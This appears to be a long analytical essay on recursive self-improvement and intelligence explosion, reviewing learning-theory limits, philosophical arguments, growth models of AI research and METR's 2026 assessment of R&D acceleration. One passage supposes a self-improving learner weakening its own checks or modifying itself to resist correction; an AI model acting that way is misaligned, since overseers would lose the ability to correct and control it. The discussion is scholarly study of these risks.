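A learner that keeps giving itself more ways to fit its data may eventually be able to fit any data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when this invalidates a standard guarantee of learning. Under this guarantee, a number of examples fixed in advance will almost always be enough to find a rule nearly as good as the best one available, whatever process generates the examples.

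Whether the guarantee holds depends on the VC dimension of the rules, the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. Consider rules that divide a line at one place and label one side "yes" and the other "no". They can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points "yes, no, yes", so their VC dimension is 2. Rules based on polynomials of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1. With degree 19, a learner can match any labels on 20 points, even random ones, and the rule it finds may be useless for predicting the next label.

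Suppose the learner can raise the degree whenever this increases its utility on the data it has. Wang, Dorchen and Jin proved that the guarantee still holds if and only if all the rules the learner could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting the rules available at each stage isn't enough, because infinitely many stages, each with only one rule and so a VC dimension of zero, can together have an infinite VC dimension.

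The guarantee doesn't always fail. The proof that it can fail relies on two assumptions, that the learner's utility includes a bonus for greater capacity and that the learner can always increase its capacity without fitting the data less well. Setting a maximum degree would prevent the failure. Changing only the learning procedure, for example by adjusting its step size, does not increase the VC dimension.

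They recommend accepting a change only if the new rules stay within a family whose capacity was limited in advance and the error on separate test data falls by at least 2ε + τ. ε is the possible error in the test results, and τ is the improvement required. If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 7 points. The true error then very probably falls by at least 1 point with each accepted change. If it starts at 30% and the best available rule has an error of 10%, the learner can accept at most 20 changes.

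The learner must not be able to weaken the checks, or it could remove the protection they provide while pursuing its utility. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends this concern to human feedback, which could lose its effect if an agent modified itself in ways that made it harder to correct.

The theory describes worst cases. Its proofs assume that examples come independently from an unchanging source, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn far better than such bounds predict. A system can also lose the guarantee and still learn. Solomonoff induction has infinite VC dimension because it considers every computable hypothesis, but it learns because it favors simple ones. The number of examples it needs depends on how complex the true hypothesis is, so no number set in advance is enough for every case. A program that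 never modifies itself can also lack the guarantee if it starts with too many possible rules.

### Who has to do the rewriting?

The experiments show that rewriting a scaffold can be very useful, but they are weaker evidence that a system has to do the rewriting itself. On SWE-bench, the DGM's best agent performed about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but worse than the best proprietary agents. On the non-coding tasks, versions of the DGM that people had adapted by hand got results close to those of the hyperagents.

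Copying the improved scaffolds to another model gives even clearer evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played no part in developing the DGM's best scaffold, yet it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with it, compared with 19% with the starting scaffold. An agent could therefore have the improved abilities without ever having modified itself, if somebody gave it the right program.

Self-modification helped in finding the right program. The versions with a fixed modifier stopped improving early or achieved less, so using improved agents to make the next improvements was worthwhile. A separate, regularly upgraded system for designing agents might have done as well, but these experiments didn't test this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested that later systems could rewrite their own training scripts and so change the underlying model, which would test Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI much more fully. The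 results so far support self-rewriting as an efficient way to search for better programs, but they don't show any ability that a system could acquire only by rewriting itself.

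## Whether an intelligence explosion is possible under each definition

An intelligence explosion could happen without any system rewriting itself, if each system designed a more intelligent successor. The successors would also have to keep getting better at designing intelligent systems, and whether they would depends partly on what "more intelligent" means.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

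The argument goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) and has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

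Under the definition in step 1, the machine must be good at designing machines, but a system that only matches the median adult may not be.

Even a machine that meets the definition might not start an explosion, because the argument doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than those designers.

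The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a more careful version with three premises:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Within further decades, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise has an exception for "defeaters", such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in building the next system. Since the last two steps may take decades, the argument could succeed without a rapid takeoff.

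Chalmers supports premise 2 by pointing out that people can usually improve a new technology soon after inventing it. This isn't true of every way to create intelligence. Emulating a human brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent, and parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. But programmers can improve nearly any program, and he expects the same of learning algorithms.

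Only premise 3 needs a measure of intelligence. It relies on every system designing a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed proportion, δ. This assumes that a gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in the ability to design intelligence, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If δ is 10%, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers.

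The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains has a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his argument excludes shrinking gains, because every step is at least δ. This is correct, but his argument then depends on whether steps of that size would continue. Chalmers agreed that this was the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

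He also reported a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers could teach even better teachers, so there would be a teaching explosion. Few people expect such an explosion, probably because a pupil's brain limits what even the best teacher can achieve. Defenders of the original argument have to show that designing AI is different from teaching.

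Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is that small differences between designers can have large results. He suggests that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to invent a computer, while the average person would have invented nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it concerns the ability to design machines rather than intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have done what he did. Both replies are convincing. The example shows that large returns are possible at one point, which is much less than proportionality requires.

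### The choice of scale

A proportionate gain on one scale may not be proportionate on another. Suppose four successive systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8, so that each is twice as intelligent as the one before. On a scale that uses the base-2 logarithms of those scores, the same systems score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last two steps are now gains of 100% and 50%, and the percentages keep shrinking if the doubling continues on the original scale. Chalmers accepts that nearly any measure for which his argument works has a rescaled version for which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting.

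He also offers a version without a general measure of intelligence. Suppose that systems with more of some capacity G, such as programming ability, can create systems with proportionately more of it. If large enough gains in G also bring gains in another capacity, H, such as a particular kind of reasoning, then H will explode too. For example, a hundredfold gain in H might require a thousandfold gain in G, which would take 73 generations if G grew by 10% in each.

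This answers people who deny that intelligence is a single thing, but it still needs a scale for G on which ratios make sense. People might agree on a scale more easily for programming than for intelligence, perhaps one based on how long a task takes. We could then ask whether an explosion in programming ability is possible, but Chalmers says it is an open question how far other abilities would rise with it, because abilities that are correlated in humans may not be correlated in machines.

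### Hutter's ceiling

Universal intelligence, by contrast, gives an exact number, but that number has a maximum. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that every agent's Υ lies between 0 and 1 and is at most AIXI's. At face value, this makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

He illustrates the ceiling with a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe. A program can learn a perfect strategy by playing against itself, and after that nothing can play more intelligently. A faster computer would only find the same moves sooner.

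Chess has a perfect strategy too, but probably no computer could ever carry it out, so programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the time t that has passed. It approaches 1 steadily and nothing explodes. But someone could measure the same program by 1/(1 − I) instead:

| Time | Intelligence I | 1/(1 − I) |
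|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

The last column goes to infinity as t approaches 1, although the program plays the same games on either scale. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a gain of 0.001 is always tiny, and doubts that the infinity in the last column represents a real explosion.

The rescaled number is sometimes a useful measure, however. Suppose I is the chance of completing one step of a long task without a mistake. Then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of steps up to and including the first mistake. With I = 0.99, a system completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time, and with I = 0.999 it does so 90% of the time. Someone who needs long tasks done would have good reason to call the second system much better, even though its I is only 0.009 higher.

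Because Υ has a ceiling, no agent's score can grow forever by a fixed step or a fixed percentage. But nobody knows where humans are on the scale, so we don't know how much room there is above us. If humans scored 0.01, the score could still rise nearly a hundredfold, enough for many of Chalmers's generations. If humans scored 0.6, it couldn't even double. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the top but says he can't rule it out, partly because behavior that people once considered irrational often looks sensible once someone identifies the right goal. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum.

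The ceiling also doesn't limit what a more intelligent system could do to the world. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents that were all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which of them survives or holds power, much as a split second can decide a race. The weights in Υ strengthen this point, because mastering a very complex environment adds almost nothing to the score, as the example of Deep Blue showed. If finding cures for diseases were a problem of similar complexity, a system could go from finding none to finding them all with no noticeable change in Υ.

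### More speed or more intelligence?

Another argument predicts an explosion of speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and human-level AI takes over designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite if the laws of physics allowed it. Chalmers credits this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

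Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. Hutter finds the two hard to separate, and explores the problem by imagining a society of software minds in a virtual world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra power only adds inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation. This should improve their decisions, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information.

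Outside observers would soon be unable to follow events. Hutter adds that the society would have reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Both the inhabitants and the observers might therefore never experience an intelligence explosion. Chalmers is more inclined to think that the inhabitants would, because they would probably have some unaccelerated processes for comparison, and because better algorithms would change what the minds could do as well as how fast they did it.

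Extra speed could have large effects even if it doesn't count as intelligence. In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) considers a human-level AI that never improves its software but runs on hardware 1,000 times as fast. It could read a book in a second, complete a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, and thinks the gap between it and us would be at least as large as the gap between us and dogs. In Legg and Hutter's model, such a being's speed would not count toward its intelligence, because the environment always waits for the agent's next action.

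From these arguments, Hutter predicted that this century may bring a technological explosion. He expected it to include an explosion of speed, but not necessarily one of intelligence. He also expected competition for computing power to favor agents that come closer and closer to AIXI.

### Scores that count resources or stop at the human level

Speed counts for much more in Goertzel's efficient pragmatic general intelligence, which divides an agent's success by the resources it uses. Suppose an agent achieves a success of 0.9 with 100 units of computation, and a rewrite lets it behave exactly the same with 1 unit. Its score rises from 0.009 to 0.9. This score could therefore explode without any change in what the agent achieves, until the agent approached the smallest amount of computation the task requires. The agent would probably use the saved computation for something, but the score would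 have exploded before it did.

Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency is higher for systems that learn from less experience, but it too has a limit. A player of the Two Coins Game can't know which way the coins are biased before seeing a toss, and a few tosses give only weak evidence. Once a system draws every available conclusion from its experience, greater intelligence can't reduce the experience it needs. Systems are probably far from this limit on many practical problems, so their efficiency could still increase a lot before they reached it.

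Tests that compare a system with humans usually reach their maximum score at a much lower level of ability. A system can't score more than 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and *Levels of AGI* has no level above "superhuman". A system at the top of either scale could become much more capable without its result changing, so these ceilings are not evidence that progress must stop. The ceiling on Υ is different because AIXI is the best possible agent by that standard, but it doesn't show that an agent's effects are limited either.

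Wang's definition does not give a single score for intelligence, so the proportionality thesis has no definite meaning under it unless someone chooses one aspect of adaptation to measure.

### Intelligence that belongs to a situation

Chollet rejected the idea of an explosion in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, two years before he published his formula. He argued that intelligence is always specialized for a situation. A human brain is good at the problems of a human life, and would not be much use in the body of an octopus. The brain is also only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and much of what people can do comes from tools and knowledge inherited from earlier generations. If only the brain improved, some other part of the system would soon become the bottleneck. Chollet also noted that people with exceptionally high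 IQs rarely have an exceptional effect on the world.

He also treated science as an existing self-improving system. Scientists build instruments and computers that help them do more science, but in his view progress has been roughly linear even though the number of scientists and their resources have grown exponentially.

These are good reasons to doubt that an isolated program could think its way to unlimited power, but they apply less clearly to AI that has robots, laboratories and the internet. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn raised similar objections, with Heylighen emphasizing embodiment and Nunn emphasizing culture. Chalmers replied that AI can have these things too, since it could have a robotic body and live among other intelligent systems. But if the body and the surroundings have to improve along with the mind, each round of improvement includes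 building and testing physical things, which may take much longer than rewriting code.

*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* traces many disagreements about the singularity to people using both "AI" and "singularity" in several senses. "AI" can mean a system that behaves exactly like a human mind, one that solves problems only humans could solve before, or one with the same cognitive functions as a human. Whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends on which sense is used. A system that behaves exactly like a human mind would be no more intelligent than a human. A collection of problem-solvers could surpass people on one problem after another even if none of its members could design a better collection.

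Wang and his colleagues favor a system that follows the same general principles of thought as humans but has its own body and experience. They conclude that it would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so it would not be "smarter than a human" in every respect. They also think that people would have to understand intelligence well to build such a system, so its behavior would remain understandable in principle. They therefore see no reason why AGI must lead to a future that people can't comprehend or control.

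The conclusion about tasks follows fairly naturally from Wang's definition, since experience shapes what an adaptive system can do. But it doesn't exclude an explosion in the tasks that matter most for AI research. A system could be much worse than people at comforting a child and still be far better at designing its successor. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* is more convincing when it criticizes both sides' methods. Many predictions of what AI will do simply extend past trends, and many claims about what it can't do assume that computers must always work in traditional ways.

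### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further improvement a system gets by reinvesting an improvement in its own thinking. He compares this return with k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to in a pile of uranium. Suppose the first improvement has size 1 and each later one is k times as large as the one before. If k is 0.9, the improvements add up to 10 and the process dies out. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth improvement after the first is about 117 times as large as the first.

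A rapid takeoff needs short rounds of improvement as well as good returns, because k measures the growth per round and not how long a round takes. In the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons arrived late, which slowed each round. Yudkowsky explains that if k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, an improvement that a system makes by editing its own code can take effect within minutes, while one that requires a new chip factory takes years.

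Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Exponentially more computing is needed for each equal gain in performance. If a million units of work bring a gain of log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, adding those 20 units to the original million increases the gain by only about 0.00003.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI behaves like the world economy, in which people have reinvested their discoveries for a long time and growth has been roughly exponential. No single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.
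- **Explosion (k well above 1).** An AI improves its software, acquires more hardware, and uses its greater intelligence to find the next improvement before the easy ones run out.

He favors the last. Human ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become exponentially harder to find. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to make their own brains larger or faster, so an AI that could do so should improve faster than human civilization has. He calls the first point "incredibly oversimplified" in the paper. It is also indirect, because evolution did not become a better designer as brains improved. The history of our ancestors may therefore show how hard the next improvement was to find, but not how much a more intelligent designer would help.

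The approach partly answers two of the earlier objections. A ceiling on intelligence doesn't keep k below 1 today, since a process can accelerate for a long time before it nears a limit. And unlike uranium, an intelligent system can look for ways around whatever is slowing it down, so a bottleneck may not last. Hutter, by contrast, considers an explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even if algorithms improve. He gives little argument for this, and the question matters because an AI could change software faster than anything else.

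Richard Loosemore and Goertzel also defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion in *Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable* (2012). They considered possible obstacles, including slow experiments, hardware costs and communication delays, and concluded that none was likely to prevent an explosion. Thorstad reports that they had in mind general intelligence at least two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. This assumes a scale on which ratios are meaningful. On the scale of Υ, a hundredfold rise is possible only if humans score below 0.01, and a thousandfold rise only if they score below 0.001.

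Their argument requires an AGI that understands its own design well enough to improve it, and Goertzel doubted that early systems would. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), he considered a sudden takeoff very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress toward that point to be fairly gradual. The two positions are compatible because a system could meet a median-human definition of AGI years before it met Goertzel's condition for improving itself.

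### Is generality a threshold?

The definitions with scores treat intelligence as a matter of degree, but some people think a system becomes general at a certain level and its prospects then change completely. Hall asks whether there is a "universal" level of learning, above which a program can improve itself without limit and below which every learner eventually gets stuck.

Much of the evidence he reviews is against such a level. Chimpanzees learn, but will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Individual humans don't improve explosively either. The best-known self-improving programs of early AI, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, worked well at first but then stopped making progress. A more general reason to doubt that such a level exists is that a fast learner needs strong built-in assumptions, which restrict what it can learn.

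On the other side, Hall points to the huge difference between humans and our closest relatives. Neanderthals had larger brains than ours, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He thinks a general learning ability best explains what humans have done since. His strongest example is the scientific community, which outlives its members and abandons old assumptions when they fail. He sees no limit to what it can learn. He concludes that universal learners are possible, because if we can build a machine as intelligent as a human, we can build one that works like a community of scientists.

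Chollet and Hall therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same example. Both could be partly right, since science may be able to learn anything in the long run and still progress at a steady pace. A universal learner in Hall's sense has no final limit, but his definition doesn't include a rate of improvement.

Hall himself expected a slow takeoff. He suspected the average person is just below the universal level, so human-level AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before their improvement became unlimited. He also thought early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Programming was among the first kinds of skilled work that AI did well, so this prediction now looks wrong, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay.

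Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. He compares generality to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation. A system just short of Turing-completeness is fundamentally more limited than one that has it. Humans seem to have crossed a similar line, because with pen and paper we can model any mathematical object, from particles to markets. Ruthenis adds that an embedded agent needs this ability because the world is larger than its mind, and the agent can't know in advance what kinds of pattern it will have to understand.

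The analogy to Turing-completeness supports the existence of a threshold better than a jump in ability. Many very simple machines are Turing-complete without being good at anything. Turing-complete machines also differ greatly in efficiency, and most of what people want from an AGI depends on efficiency.

Ruthenis allows for a delay between crossing the threshold and becoming highly capable. The general part of a system may at first have little computing power, or the system may use it rarely and rely on older habits. Modern humans, for example, were hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilizations. But the delay could also be very short, because language models already have far more computing power and knowledge than a minimal general intelligence would need. If training suddenly produced the missing ability, the result might be strongly superhuman within the same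 run.

This makes the view difficult to test, because a system that had just crossed the threshold would behave much like one that had not. Ruthenis thought language models were still below it, since they had a vast store of ready-made abstractions but could not create new ones while they worked. The later results on ARC-AGI-3, where models learned hidden games in fewer actions than most human testers, are hard to reconcile with that description of current models. These models may have crossed the threshold, or the games may need only new combinations of familiar abstractions. Without a way to tell from a model's behavior which is true, the threshold view gives little guidance about when an explosion would begin.

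### Can the growth last?

Thorstad grants that general intelligence exists and is measurable, and that machines may reach the human level. He objects to the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. A system that doubled its intelligence every two years would need twenty years for a thousandfold increase, so an explosion has to be faster than that and last. World population grew at an accelerating rate for part of the twentieth century, and one model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is expected to level off at about 11 billion.

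Thorstad holds that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find as the easier ones are used up. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. He attributes this growing difficulty to the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with AI would not remove it.

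Chips nevertheless kept improving throughout that period, because companies greatly increased the money and labor they put into research. This supports his claim that each improvement takes more effort than the last, but it also shows that growth can continue if the effort grows fast enough. In an explosion, the AI would supply the additional effort itself. The definition of intelligence doesn't determine whether it could increase that effort fast enough.

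Bottlenecks can also limit how fast a system improves. If an algorithm spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, speeding up the rest can never make it more than ten times as fast. A designer may find a different algorithm that doesn't need those steps, but nobody can avoid every physical process. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and one slow process can hold up the rest. Thorstad also points out that transistors are already approaching the size of atoms.

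Thorstad's last reason for doubting an intelligence explosion concerns how intelligence is measured. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research that found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs. He challenges defenders of an explosion to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially.

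For chess and Go, this evidence depends heavily on the scale. Both games measure players' strength in Elo points, and every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points in each of three decades has made linear progress in Elo, but its odds have risen from 1:1 to 1,000:1, which is exponential growth. Neither measure shows whether the program's intelligence grew linearly or exponentially. Thorstad's other examples don't use Elo, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

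Together, his arguments make sustained growth through many orders of magnitude look unlikely unless there is much better evidence for it than Chalmers provides. They count less against a shorter burst. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder a process that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The tenfold limit in his example is far below what Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind, but AI researchers who thought ten times as fast as humans could still do a decade's thinking in a year. Their progress would then depend on how long they had to wait for experiments.

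## How fast AI can speed up AI research

Two identical AGIs could lead to very different takeoffs, because the time an AGI would need to produce something far more capable depends on how hard AI is to improve and how long each improvement takes. No definition of intelligence specifies either of these.

### Three routes to better AI

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement by analogy with the ways humans became more capable.

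In AI, genetic improvement means improving designs, including code, training methods and chip layouts. A better design raises the level a system could reach with ideal data and enough computing power. For example, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. AI systems can change their designs much faster than evolution changes human genes, so genetic improvement could matter far more for AI than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

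Memetic improvement is the AI equivalent of human culture and works through reusable data and knowledge. A proof, a simulator or a software tool saves effort for every system that needs it later, and developers can train the next model on what the current one produced. AlphaZero improved this way while its design stayed fixed.

Cooperative improvement works through division of labor. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein, even with every relevant textbook, could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Specialists save resources, and a group that uses the savings to add members can support narrower specialties. Groups of AI agents currently gain more from working in parallel than from specializing, since the "specialists" are often one model with different instructions. It is unclear how important cooperative improvement will be.

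Only genetic improvement, which changes a system's design, resembles self-modification, and the better design usually goes to the next system. For example, a model that writes training code for its successor doesn't change its own program or weights. Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds do modify themselves, but a rule against self-modification would still allow most recursive improvement.

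All three routes need a way to tell better systems from worse ones. Genewein and colleagues warn that improvement may stall or degenerate if feedback can't keep up with it, and nobody yet has a good test of general ability far above the human level.

### A model of the feedback

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyzed the loop with a simple growth model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI does per unit of computing, and let E be all the research effort spent on software so far. The model assumes that

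A = c · Eʳ,

where c is a constant. Each doubling of cumulative effort therefore brings r doublings of efficiency.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling also requires 2^(1/r) times as much additional effort as the last one did. It therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

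times as long. If r is 2, the effort required rises by a factor of 1.41 while the rate of work doubles, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, the effort required quadruples and each doubling takes twice as long.

The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would take if the first took six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
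|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 510 years |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | about 10 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 20 months |

All five rows could start with the same AGI, with the same universal intelligence, efficiency at learning skills and rank among human experts, because r describes how hard AI software is to improve. A strict definition of AGI could guarantee that the system can do the research, as the model assumes, but not that r is above 1. Hutter's bound on universal intelligence doesn't determine r either.

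If r stayed above 1 forever, efficiency would become infinite in finite time, as speed does in Solomonoff's argument. Davidson and Houlden (2025) avoided this by adding a limit on how efficient software can become. Their version also accounts for the initial speed-up from automating research and the diminishing returns from many researchers working in parallel.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. Tadepalli compares the published results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Ege Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 for computer chess, while Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson give only a range, from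 1 to 4.

Most of the ranges for r include values both above and below 1, so the evidence is compatible with progress either speeding up or slowing down. The estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research and companies were rapidly buying more chips. If some of the gains came from running more experiments on those chips, dividing by the growth in staff overestimates r for a world with a fixed number of chips.

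Tadepalli objects that the model treats enough mediocre researchers as equal to an excellent one. In his example, the model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

His own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even an unlimited supply of AI labor can multiply the output of a human research team by at most

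(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ)).

σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the maximum speedup is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90% of them. If σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and the maximums fall to 2 and 10. Greater capability alone isn't enough for an explosion either, because it spreads a fixed amount of AI labor over more tasks. An explosion requires the returns to research to exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability.

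Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to estimate how fast capability grows. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about the length of research tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still requires people.

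Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both conditions hold, though the second only barely. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both held in 49% of cases. He doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. The speed of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

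An explosion in this technical sense can also be fairly slow. In the simpler model, an r of 1.07 makes each doubling take 96% as long as the last. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about four years, compared with five years at a constant pace.

Tadepalli's model leaves out some important possibilities. In it, AI can never automate research completely. If AI became better than any human at choosing what to investigate, this would count only as greater efficiency. The model also omits the computing power that experiments require.

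### Are experiments a bottleneck?

AI researchers would be much easier to add than human ones, who take years to train. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms make a given AI workload at least four times cheaper to run each year. At that rate, after about two years a company could run 18 AI researchers for the price of one. That would be enough to offset the fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites for computer chips, although the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

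Suppose a lab has ten ideas a week and enough chips to test ten. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100, the lab can still test only ten with the same tests. It might choose them more carefully or design smaller tests that are just as informative. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company increases its computing power per worker when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing.

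If this elasticity is above 1, enough labor can compensate for a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, the number of chips limits research output, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require proportional improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. If that were true, even a fixed human staff could produce an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

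One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to labor, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which suggested that labor was a good substitute for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

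The data can't show which version is right. There were only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They based that ratio on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate.

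The two versions also differ on what better algorithms can do for experiments. If small tests are informative enough, more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. But if researchers must test ideas at the scale of the newest models, better algorithms may not increase the number of tests, because companies will also use them to train more capable models. Direct evidence on how well small experiments predict large ones would probably help more than better data on wages and chip prices.

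### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's benchmark results, computing power, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

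METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

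A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't have to come from recursive improvement. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, about when companies began to develop reasoning models. METR's comparison period starts just before this, so the new acceleration came on top of most of the earlier one. But the earlier acceleration shows that a new training method can have an effect of similar size.

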